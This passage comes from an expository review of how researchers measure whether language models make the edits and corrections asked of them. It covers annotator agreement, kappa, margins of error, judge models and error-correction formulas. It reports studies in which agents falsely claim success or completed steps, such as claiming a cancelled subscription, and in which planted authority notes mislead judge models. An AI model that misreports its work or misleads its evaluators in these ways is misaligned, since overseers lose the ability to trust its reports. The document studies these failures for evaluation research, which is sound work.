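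Annotators' expectations can strongly influence how they judge edits to tone. Someone who reads "make the opening warmer" and then the new opening will tend to find it warm. Researchers can avoid this by showing annotators the two openings in random order, without saying which came first, and asking which is warmer or whether they are equally warm. If annotators pick the new one, the model made the edit. Jeong and colleagues used this format in a later part of their study to ask which of two summaries the patient's notes supported better.

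Annotators also shouldn't know which model wrote a text, since they may expect more of a famous or newer one. Removing the model's name isn't enough, because anyone who had seen a few of GPT-3.5's lists of complaints would soon recognise the next one. A researcher could reduce the problem by rewriting every list in the same format, as long as this doesn't make vague edits clearer. An automatic verdict could also bias annotators, so they shouldn't see one beforehand. Kikuta hid the judge model's verdict from the person checking it.

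Training helps people apply labels consistently. *HalluVerse25* (2025), a collection of sentences with invented facts edited into them, had two native speakers label each pair of original and edited sentences. Before labeling, they attended a 45-minute session and received written definitions with examples. For proposed edits, the most useful examples would be borderline ones like the double period.

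When annotators disagree, researchers need a way to choose the final label. Jeong and colleagues took the majority label. In *HalluVerse25* the two annotators discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus, and Raheja and colleagues also resolved conflicts together with the annotators. *LLM-REVal* counted an issue as improved only if both judges independently said so, so any disagreement counted as no improvement. Discussion probably gives the best labels, because one person has often missed something, but a confident annotator can also sway a hesitant one. Researchers should keep the original labels whichever method they use, because agreement after discussion is always high and doesn't show how hard the judgments were.

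### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that two annotators each mark the same 100 proposed edits as done or not done:

| | B: done | B: not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: done | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: not done | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They agree on 82 edits, so their raw agreement is 82%. This sounds good, but both of them say "done" most of the time, and two people who did that without reading anything would also agree often. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. (This two-person version is Cohen's kappa.) Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

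$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A says "done" 80% of the time and B 78%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "done" on $0.80 \times 0.78 = 62.4\%$ of the edits and both would say "not done" on $0.20 \times 0.22 = 4.4\%$. Adding these gives $p_e = 0.668$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.668}{1 - 0.668} = \frac{0.152}{0.332} \approx 0.46$$

The annotators' kappa was a little under 0.5, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

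The table also shows that the annotators agreed less often on "not done" labels than on "done" labels. Between them, they gave 158 "done" labels, and the other annotator agreed with 140 of these (89%). They gave 42 "not done" labels, and the other agreed with only 24 (57%). The lower figure is more worrying because the point of the study is to find edits that the model failed to make. The measured success rate also depends heavily on how disagreements are settled. Under the rule in *LLM-REVal*, the model made 70% of its edits, but if one "done" vote were enough, the rate would be 88%.

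Researchers often sort kappa values into fixed, labelled bands. *HalluVerse25* calls agreement "substantial" from 0.60 up to 0.80 and "perfect" from 0.80, and reports 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish. Such bands can mislead because kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the annotators. If the 82 agreements above had been 41 "done" and 41 "not done", with the disagreements split evenly, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.64.

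Kikuta compared a person's answers with the judge model's on 100 cases, and they agreed on 93, for a kappa of 0.86. Kappa was this high partly because the judge model had accepted half of the cases and rejected the other half, which fixes chance agreement at 50%. If both had answered "yes" 90% of the time, the same 93% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.61.

Kappa can fall to about zero even when annotators agree almost completely. Three nurses judged whether each of 25 clinical edits was reasonable, which gave three pairs of votes per edit and 75 pairs in all. The votes matched in 69 pairs, or 92%. But 72 of the 75 votes were "Reasonable", so two votes drawn at random would also match about 92% of the time. A version of kappa for three raters therefore comes out just below zero. The low value reflects how little the edits differed in reasonableness, and doesn't mean that the nurses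 were guessing.

The same will happen with a model that makes nearly all of its proposed edits. One remedy is to add decoys, such as edit lists paired with the wrong rewrite, and see whether annotators reject them. Another is to add cases that a model or a program has flagged as possible omissions. These flagged cases make kappa more informative, but they also make the model being tested look worse than it is, so the researcher has to exclude them or give them less weight when calculating the realisation rate.

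Agreement also depends on the kind of question. In a second exercise, Jeong and colleagues asked three nurse practitioners whether each of 25 edits changed the clinical content, and whether most clinicians would make the edit or it was a matter of personal taste. All three agreed on 21 edits for the first question but only 16 for the second. Checking whether a model followed the instruction "replace 'folks' with 'visitors'" is like the first question, while checking "make the opening warmer" is closer to the second. A study that pools the two kinds will report an average that understates agreement on the first and overstates it on the second.

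### A checker that matches people who barely agree

Whether an agent followed its plan can be hard to judge, even when every step is concrete. Oota and colleagues took 100 runs from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, in which an agent had declared a plan and then acted freely. Two people independently judged whether the actions preserved the structure of the plan. They agreed on 71 runs, with a kappa of 0.35. Kappa was only 0.19 for one model, Qwen3.6, though the sample included just 18 of its runs.

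An example in the paper suggests why. The agent planned to carry one pillow to the sofa and then go back for another. It took the first pillow and immediately tried to take the second. It then went to the sofa, put the first pillow down, and returned for the second as planned. One reader could call the early attempt a harmless extra action, and another could say it broke the order of the plan.

The researchers also had a rule-based checker, which matches each declared step to an action and requires the matches to come in the right order, with extra actions allowed in between. Its agreement with the two annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.31 and 0.34. Oota and colleagues argue that this doesn't point to a systematic bias in the checker, because the annotators disagree with each other about as much as the checker disagrees with them.

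That is a fair reading, but it doesn't show that the checker is accurate. If half of the runs truly preserve the plan and each annotator independently misjudges a share $e$ of all runs, the expected kappa between the two annotators is $(1 - 2e)^2$. A kappa of 0.35 then gives an $e$ of about 20%. A checker that was always right would have a kappa of $1 - 2e$, or 0.59, with each annotator, so the kappa between the annotators is not a ceiling. On the same assumptions, a checker that scores 0.31 and 0.34 is wrong in 21% to 24% of runs, slightly more often than either annotator.

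The assumptions may not hold. The annotators may have made few mistakes but interpreted "preserve the plan" differently. In that case, there was no single right answer for the checker to match, and adding more annotators would not help until the guide included a rule for the second pillow. The checker and the annotators could also make the same mistake, such as accepting any action that mentions the right object. Their agreement would then overstate the checker's accuracy.

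The kappas are also imprecise because there are only 100 runs. The 95% margin on 0.35 is about 0.2 either way, so the data can't distinguish 0.31 from 0.35, or either of them from 0.5. It would be more informative to have the annotators discuss the 29 runs they disagreed on, then compare the checker with the labels they settled on. Otherwise, the researchers could report how often the checker matched the annotators' shared label on the other 71. Those runs are probably easier, but a checker that did badly on them would clearly be at fault.

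### How far off a rate can be

Even with perfect annotators, a rate from a sample of edits will differ from the rate over all the edits that the model might propose. If the edits are a random sample of size $n$ and the model made a share $p$ of them, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that. For 80 edits made out of 100, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the margin is about 8 points and the true rate plausibly lies between 72% and 88%. The margin is widest, at nearly 10 points, when the model makes half of its edits. Halving the margin takes four times as many edits. At the nurses' pace of 18 minutes per judgment, three judgments on each of 400 edits would take 360 hours. (Most proposed edits are much quicker to check than a hospital summary.)

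In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of models that repair software, people inspected the models' patches alongside their intermediate outputs. The study covered three models and three repair tasks. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers chose a sample size to give a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. This takes about 96 cases from a large set and fewer from a small one.

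The formula doesn't work when every edit in the sample gets the same label. If all 25 edits are judged reasonable, then $p = 1$ and the margin is zero, which would mean that every edit outside the sample was reasonable too. But if 11% of all the edits were unreasonable, a random sample of 25 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The clinical sample is therefore compatible with roughly one unreasonable edit in nine.

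Edits from the same list also tend to succeed or fail together, for instance when a model forgets the second half of its list. A hundred edits from 20 rewrites therefore give less information than a hundred edits from 100 rewrites. If each list has five edits and the correlation between them is 0.3, the variance of the estimated success rate is $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$ times as large. The 100 edits are then equivalent to about 45 independent ones, and the margin of error on a rate of 80% grows from 8 points to nearly 12. Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one edit from each pair of summaries. In a study of edit lists, taking one edit per list would estimate the average of each text's rate rather than the pooled rate, unless the researcher gave long lists more weight.

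Comparing two models takes even larger samples, because both rates are uncertain. If one model makes 80 of its 100 proposed edits and another makes 88 of 100, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the 8-point lead could be due to chance. Giving both models the same source texts helps a little, because neither gets an easier set, but each model will still write its own list of edits.

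## Can a program or another model do the judging?

Human annotation is too slow for a study with thousands of edits, so researchers often use software for most of the judging. A program can run fixed checks, such as counting words. A judge model can read the source, the edit list and the rewrite and give a verdict, as a person would.

### What a program can check

Programs are good at checking edits with a countable result. To check "replace 'folks' with 'visitors' throughout" in the library notice, a program can search the rewrite for "folks" and find the one the model missed. It can check a word limit or the removal of "can't" just as easily, and it gives the same answer every time.

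Judge models are less reliable than their consistent verdicts suggest. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four of them check performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no questions, 90 times per document. Each judge's verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But when the question was whether a review kept to 200 words, the judges' explanations gave different counts for the same text, such as 185 in one run and 192 in another. On average, a judge's most common count appeared in only 19% of its runs. Shergadwala recommends using code for everything that code can verify and keeping judge models for qualities like tone. The verdicts on tone were even more consistent than the others, though consistency, which is what the study measured, doesn't show that they were correct.

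Simple rules also give wrong results. A search for "folks" would pass a rewrite that deleted every sentence containing the word, and a search for apostrophes would count "the library's" as a contraction.

Edits of tone or structure are even harder for a program to check. A text search can't detect whether an opening is warmer, and a program can confirm that the apology moved to the top only if the model kept its wording. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, a benchmark from 2026, uses a judge model to give a score from 0 to 10 on each constraint that rules can't check.

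Rules for agents have similar gaps. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-service desk where an agent must look up an order, read the refund policy and check eligibility before issuing a refund. It inserted single faults into correct runs and tested whether a program with eight rules could detect them. The program caught every fault of four types but none of the other two, which were skipping the policy and adding an invented promise to the final reply. An additional rule that required the full sequence of steps caught every case where the agent skipped the policy. But when a model controlled the agent, that rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original program had passed.

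### How the Agent GPA judge scores a plan

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, a paper mostly by researchers at the data company Snowflake, presents the most developed judge of plan adherence as part of its Agent GPA (Goal-Plan-Action) framework. The framework uses one model, Claude Sonnet 4 in most of the experiments, as several judges, each with its own instructions to look for one kind of failure.

The plan-adherence judge first looks for sections labelled "PLAN". If there are none, it infers the plan from the agent's written thinking or to-do list. If that fails too, it has to reply that it cannot find a plan. The instructions forbid it from filling gaps in the plan by looking at what the agent did, which makes sense because a plan reconstructed from the actions would always match them.

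The judge then copies out the plan and notes each deviation from it. When the agent replans, the judge copies out the new plan and repeats the process. This matters because the search agent in the study wrote a new plan about every four tool calls. Judging each action by the latest plan is fair to an agent that changes its plan because a web page is missing, but it also lets an agent drop a difficult step by leaving it out of the next plan. A separate judge of plan quality checks whether the agent had a good reason to replan.

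The score ranges from 0 to 3. A run gets 3 if the agent completed every step correctly, or explicitly justified any deviation by something outside its control. It gets 0 if the agent skipped, reordered or replaced several steps without a meaningful explanation. The instructions group 1 and 2 together as "middle scores", for runs with minor deviations that have a plausible explanation. The score therefore depends partly on how well the agent explains its deviations, and a 2 doesn't mean that the agent carried out two thirds of its plan.

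To validate the judges, the researchers used 117 runs of a research agent answering questions that often required web searches. They developed the judges on about half the runs and tested them on the other 59, which people had scored on the same scale. With scores of 1 and 2 merged, the plan-adherence judge gave the same score as the human annotators on 51 of the 59 runs (86%). On the full scale, its score was within one point of theirs on 58 runs, though this is a lenient test with only four possible scores. Kappa was 0.77.

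The judge did less well at identifying individual errors. Annotators marked 281 errors in the test runs and classed 65 of them as failures of plan adherence. The judge caught 58 of the 65 (89%), but only 52% of its flags were correct. The paper suggests that the 52% figure is too low because the judges also found real errors that the annotators had missed. But the published rates fit exactly if every flag counted was on one of the 281 known errors. In that case, the judge's 53 wrong flags were on real errors of some other type, such as a badly formed tool call. The figures then don't measure how often the judge flags a step that the agent carried out properly.

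Together, the framework's judges caught 267 of the 281 errors, while a single general-purpose judge caught at most 154. The paper plausibly attributes the difference to the narrower questions. But using several judges also gives several chances to catch each error, which would raise the total even if none of them was better than the general one.

Other studies have found similar or higher agreement between judges and people when the criteria are explicit. Agreement was 95.7% in *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), people agreed with the judge in 41 of 50 cases about whether a step had achieved its intended result. Long records are harder to judge. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the judges agreed strongly with people on discrete checks of a coding agent's behaviour, but struggled to determine whether the agent had followed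 its instructions, which required tracking every action through long log files.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), where agents revised research reports after feedback, is the closest of these studies to text editing. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 60 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with at least 95% of them, though they could see the verdicts, which may have swayed them. The sample also contained only criteria that the judge had marked as broken by the revision, so it couldn't show whether the judge had missed any damage.

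### Where judge models go wrong

A judge may infer that an agent carried out a step because the task succeeded. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent completes a task by breaking the required procedure. In Mohammadi's simulation, an agent could refund the right amount without checking eligibility and still give the same final reply as in a correct run. A judge that saw only the customer's request and this reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

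Judges also tend to accept a model's own report of what it did. A rewrite often comes with a note such as "I've replaced 'folks' throughout", and agents produce similar reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judge models on customer-service runs in which some agents had falsely reported success. Given a false success and a real one, the best combination of judge and prompt rated the false one as more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Runs that ended in confident language scored about 0.3 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that reported failure. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer leading models, so current ones may do better.

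A judge may also give credit for a step that was only mentioned. For example, a model that proposes to "explain how to return books" might write "See below for how to return books" and put nothing below. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that narrate a plan and end with a polished confirmation although the booking failed. One of Mohammadi's agents ended its reply by saying it had cancelled a subscription, but none of its actions had touched the subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run.

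Even judges that can look up the facts are easy to mislead. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges tools to check an agent's work and added a false note that appeared to come from an authority. The note led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts, even though the judge had collected decisive evidence against the note.

### Whether better prompts help

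The Agent GPA instructions are meant to prevent several of these errors. They include the rule that a good result doesn't excuse a skipped step, and they require the plan-adherence judge to cite the part of the log where each problem occurred. These rules are sensible, but the paper compares whole prompts, so it doesn't show how much any one rule helps.

Mohammadi tested an instruction separately. When a fault left the final reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step but was told to judge only the reply flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the matching correct ones. Telling the same model to check each step raised the difference to 100 points. That instruction didn't make it check the reply, however, and the difference for invented promises was only 18 points. The step-checking judge also did worse on natural mistakes than on inserted ones. When a model controlled the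 agent, the judge flagged 6 of the 13 faulty runs that the rule-based program found.

Advani's results are less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 with either a basic prompt or a checklist, and 0.590 when told to go through the run turn by turn. Removing the agent's closing message raised the score to 0.640, so hiding the misleading claim helped more than asking the judge to be careful, though not by much. Mohammadi's results may differ because the task was different. Each fault Mohammadi inserted broke a written procedure at one step, while Advani's judges had to work out whether the agent's actions had produced the right result.

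A simple classifier that learned from labelled runs which words accompany false claims scored 0.83 on Advani's test, well above any judge model. But it depended on the vocabulary of its training data. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its average score fell to about 0.67.

Quinn and colleagues instead used labelled runs to rewrite the judge's scoring instructions automatically. The share of failed runs that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. The difference was only three runs, so it could easily be due to chance.

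For proposed edits, it makes sense to remove any summary of changes before the judge sees the rewrite. The judge could also be required to quote the old and new wording for every edit it marks as done, and a program could check that both quotations are real. This would catch invented quotations, but the judge could still misread a real one.

### Correcting a judge's rate

Replacing people with a judge model can change a result considerably. Agent GPA used another judge model to decide whether its tool-calling judge had caught each known error. That model counted 78.6% of the errors as caught, while people looking at the same prompts had counted 96.9%.

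A small human-labelled sample can correct for this kind of error. It provides two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of edits really carried out that the judge marks as done. Specificity is the share of edits not carried out that it marks as not done. If the true realisation rate is $\theta$, the judge's "done" verdicts come from two sources:

$$\text{observed rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

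The first term covers real successes, and the second covers failures that the judge passed by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

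Suppose people label 200 edits and find that the model made 160 of them. The judge marks 152 of those 160 as done, so its sensitivity is 0.95. It marks 24 of the other 40 as not done, so its specificity is 0.60. The judge then works alone on 1,000 new edits and marks 850 as done. The corrected rate is

$$\theta = \frac{0.85 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 82\%$$

The correction is small because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. The judge passed about 73 edits that the model hadn't made and rejected about 41 that it had. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below about 89%, and too low above that. If the model had made half of the edits, the raw figure would have been 67.5%.

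The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error puts the true rate in this example between about 73% and 90%, and the uncorrected 85% is well inside that range. Labelling more edits by hand would narrow the range. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample to see whether successes or failures need more labels.

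Low specificity is easiest to overlook when failures are rare. Suppose a model leaves out only 20 of 1,000 edits. The same judge would pass 8 of these, which changes the overall rate by less than a percentage point but hides two fifths of the failures. High agreement with people wouldn't rule this out, since a judge that passed everything would agree with them 98% of the time. A random sample of 200 edits would contain only about four failures, far too few to estimate specificity. Researchers can look for more failures to label, but searching only the edits the judge rejected would leave out the failures it misses.

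The judge would catch 12 real failures but also reject 49 edits that the model had made, so only a fifth of its rejections would be right. Studies that search for faults often call this problem low specificity too, because they count a fault as the positive result. Mohammadi's reply-only judge wrongly flagged 33% of correct runs. If 5% of all runs were faulty, only 9% of its flags would be right. The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

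The formula also fails if the judge's verdicts don't depend on the work. A smaller model in Mohammadi's study flagged 397 of 400 runs, including every correct one. For a judge like this, sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, so the formula divides by almost zero.

Comparing models adds another difficulty, because a judge may make different mistakes on each one's work. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against correcting several models' results with a single set of error rates. In Raunak and colleagues' translation study, GPT-4's exact edits would probably be easier for a judge to check than GPT-3.5's vague complaints, so each model would need its own human-labelled sample.

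## How reliably do models make the edits and corrections set before them?

There is little evidence about the edits that models propose for themselves. In Raunak and colleagues' translation study, people judged such edits directly, but only for two models that are now old. Researchers have much more often tested corrections from other sources, such as a program that counts words or a reader who points out a mistake. These tests are cleaner because the researcher knows what each correction requires and can often check whether the new text meets it, but they leave out the step in which the model decides what to change.

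### Listing edits before rewriting

Chang and colleagues came closest to a large test of self-proposed edits. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, rewrite 64 texts in 32 ways each, for 2,048 requests. Each request named three of the four attributes the study scored, such as formality and length, and used words like "slightly" or "much" to specify how far to change them. The researchers ran the requests under several prompts, including the two-block prompt, in which the model lists edits and then rewrites the text. Another prompt took edits from such lists and presented them to the model as the user's suggestions.

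The study judged each rewrite by where it landed. Write $z_0$ for the scores of the source text, $z^*$ for the scores the user wants and $\hat{z}$ for the scores of the rewrite. Steering error is the distance between the last two:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert \hat{z} - z^* \rVert$$

Miscalibration is the part of this error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the distance the user asked for. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from $z_0$ to $z^*$, then

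$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|(z^* - \hat{z}) \cdot u|}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}$$

One part of the error is 0 when the text changes exactly as much as the user wanted, and it grows when the text changes too little or too much. The rest of the error comes from side effects.

In the earlier example, a text moved 0.3 in reading difficulty and 0.4 in formality, which gave a side-effect score of 0.8. If the user wanted difficulty to rise by 0.5 and nothing else to change, miscalibration is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the steering error is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.45$. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, had a similar median steering error of 0.452, while picking scores at random gave 0.770.

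More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration. Llama-3.1-8B's median score fell from 0.667 under the default prompt, which forbade any other changes, to 0.444 when the researchers dropped that ban and added the extracted edits. Asking the model to list edits itself also tended to help modestly. Side effects stayed severe under every prompt, with scores clustered towards 1, the worst possible. Generating four rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better than any of the prompts, so the model could follow the request more closely than it usually did.

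None of these numbers measures whether the model made the edits it listed, because the scoring software takes the text under the heading "Rewritten text" and ignores the list above it. An earlier workshop version, Chang, Wiens and colleagues' *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* (2024), also defines success by the user's goals.

A model can carry out an edit fully and still work against the user's request. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to make a social media post more formal but easier to read. Where the post had "i know x from high school", the model began its sentence with "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". If it had listed "replace pronouns with nouns" as an edit, this would have counted as carrying it out. But the average word length rose from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which alone added about seven school grades to the reading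 difficulty.

The lists may not have been very good plans anyway. The two-block prompt contains an instruction to respond with only the rewritten text, followed by one to propose edits before the rewrite, so the model cannot obey both. The researchers also noticed that the proposed edits were much the same whether or not the prompt forbade other changes. A model planning carefully would presumably have proposed narrower edits when other changes were forbidden.

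### When the correction is exact

A failed revision is hard to interpret if the correction was wrong or incomplete. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled out both problems by having a program write the corrections. Each of 19 models produced a first draft for a writing task. After each draft, the program listed every unmet requirement, and the model could revise up to eight times. A run succeeded only if a single draft met all the requirements.

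There were three groups of 480 tasks. The exact-length tasks set an exact word count between 10 and 500 and a few words or phrases that the text had to include. For example, the model might receive a report that its draft has 112 words, the target is 100, it must delete 12, and one of the phrases is missing. The lexical tasks required particular words to appear, sometimes at fixed positions or at the ends of sentences. The compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence.

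The table gives success rates for seven of the models. The last column averages the three groups after eight revisions.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, after 1 revision | Exact length, after 8 | Lexical, after 8 | Compositional, after 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
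| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 25.1% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The best two models almost always succeeded, so nothing inherent to language models prevents them from acting on an exact correction. But the average across all 19 models was 55.5%, and size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than Llama 3.1 70B, and also outperformed several much newer systems.

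Someone who asks for a list of edits and a rewrite usually gets one rewrite, with no program to report what is still missing, so the result after one revision is more relevant to them than the result after eight. When the first draft failed an exact-length task, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired it in one revision 29% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 38% of the time. On the lexical tasks, Sol succeeded 69% of the time and Opus 25%. These tests are harsh, since a text of 99 words fails if the target is 100, and most users wouldn't mind the difference. Still, the near-perfect final scores are due in large part to the program's repeated reports.

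The quality of the first drafts doesn't explain the gap between stronger and weaker models. Jiang and colleagues gave four models identical first drafts for 240 of the exact-length tasks. On drafts written by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama succeeded 76.2% of the time, Gemma 2 9B 33.8%, Qwen3 14B 17.1% and GLM-4 9B 12.9%. Llama's lead was just as clear on the other models' drafts, and it ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points across the six comparisons. All four models did a little better on another model's drafts than on their own.

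### How a correction goes wrong

A success rate doesn't show whether a model ignored a correction or overdid it. To find out, the researchers took fixed texts, asked ten models to add or delete 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words in a single revision, and compared the requested change with the actual one. If a model followed every request exactly, its results would form a straight line on their chart, with a request for 20 more words producing 20 more words.

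Most of the curves were some distance from that line. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when told to delete words and add too little when told to add them. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. The next table shows two other models, each before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what users ask.

| Model | Length moved the right way | Length didn't change | Length ended further from the target |
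|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 30.7% | 46.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 90.1% | 5.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 39.1% | 35.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 47.4% | 49.8% | 14.2% |

(The columns overlap because a model can move the right way and overshoot so badly that it ends up further from the target.)

Instruction tuning made Llama act on the number in a length request. It made Qwen more cautious, so Qwen did less damage but left the length unchanged half of the time. Given a proposed edit like "cut about ten words", Llama would typically fail by cutting too little or too much, which might earn partial credit, while Qwen would typically fail by cutting nothing.

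The curves stayed accurate on new texts, but they were less useful for predicting what a model would do in a full run of eight revisions. A model's own curve predicted its changes in length better than a shared curve did, with an average error of 15.5 words instead of 17.5. But for six of the nine models in this comparison, predicting no change in length would have been more accurate.

Models that failed also tended to repeat an earlier draft exactly, even though the program had just reported what was wrong. This happened in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. About half of the failed exact-length and lexical runs, and 71.2% of the compositional ones, ended with three identical drafts in a row. More attempts seldom helped. When the researchers let 144 failed runs continue for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them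 by Llama 3.1 8B.

The model may repeat itself because its earlier drafts are still in the conversation and it copies them. The researchers tested this on runs that had begun to repeat, by deleting everything except the task, the current draft and the latest report. On exact-length tasks, this raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B produced a new text at the next step by 42 percentage points, but its final success rate only rose from 10.8% to 21.7%. GLM-4 9B's success rate rose from 3.3% to 8.3%. On some of the other tasks, deleting the history made the model more likely to repeat itself. The old drafts influence the next one, but removing them doesn't enable the model to make the correction.

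A model can also satisfy the report by damaging something the report doesn't cover. The required phrases in the exact-length tasks protect only a small part of the content. Llama 3.1 70B met the stated requirements in 88.1% of these tasks. This fell to 42.1% when the researchers also required that contradiction between neighbouring sentences, as measured by software, not rise. This condition is very strict, because even a tiny rise counts as a failure, but the drop suggests that many of the successful revisions included unannounced changes that made the text less coherent.

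### Corrections that describe a fault

A comment such as "this answer confuses cause and effect" is less exact than a word count, because it names a fault and leaves the model to work out the repair. An early test suggested that models were already very good at this. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, had GPT-4 write 551 flawed responses and explain what was wrong with each. ChatGPT turned each explanation into a detailed critique and a coarse one. Three models revised the responses, and ChatGPT scored how fully each revision addressed the critique on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores ranged from 4.85 to 4.99.

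The researchers concluded that models needed more help with writing critiques than with following them, because the same models scored only 3.0 to 3.7 for finding the faults themselves. The revision scores are hard to trust, though, partly because ChatGPT wrote the critiques, was one of the three revisers and marked all the revisions. Revisions based on coarse critiques also still averaged 4.77 to 4.94 when scored against detailed critiques that the revisers had never seen. A hint may have been enough, but the scoring may also have been lenient, or the faults so obvious that the models would have fixed them without any critique.

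In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran a comparison that could settle the last point. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for instance by telling the reader to import the wrong software library. They then asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to improve each answer, once with feedback about the error and once without. They repeated this with 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. They used a judge model to determine whether each revision had resolved the problem.

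| Reviser | Source of the feedback | Resolved with feedback | Resolved without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted errors | 95.6% | 86.3% | 9.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted errors | 77.9% | 42.7% | 35.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real users | 89% | 70% | 19 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Real users | 53% | 26% | 27 points |

Gemini fixed most of the planted errors without being told about them, so the 95.6% alone overstates how much it follows feedback. The small model followed the feedback less often but benefited from it more. The same could easily happen with a model's own edit list, where the strongest models may have the highest realisation rates and the least need for the list.

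Models sometimes fail to correct a wrong answer even after several explanations. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and often a worked solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models fell 15 to 25 percentage points short of that level. The researchers found that the remaining errors arose most often because models failed to use clear and accurate feedback.

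The paper calls this "feedback resistance", but it could be a lack of skill, because a model told that its derivative is wrong still has to work out the right one. The multiple-choice questions are better evidence of resistance. Models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told these were wrong, and choosing a different letter takes no mathematical skill. The researchers found no explanation in the models' confidence or in how familiar the material was. Different models also got stuck on different questions. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the shortfall is probably out of date.

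The quality of the explanation made a large difference. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points higher than when told only that its answer was wrong. But more explanation isn't always better. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) studied this with translations between European languages and into Chinese. One model translated a sentence, and another scored the translation and commented on it. The researchers then had the comments rewritten in a short and a long version. Both kept the score, the main fault and the recommendation, and the long version also kept the supporting detail. The translator revised its translation using one of the two versions.

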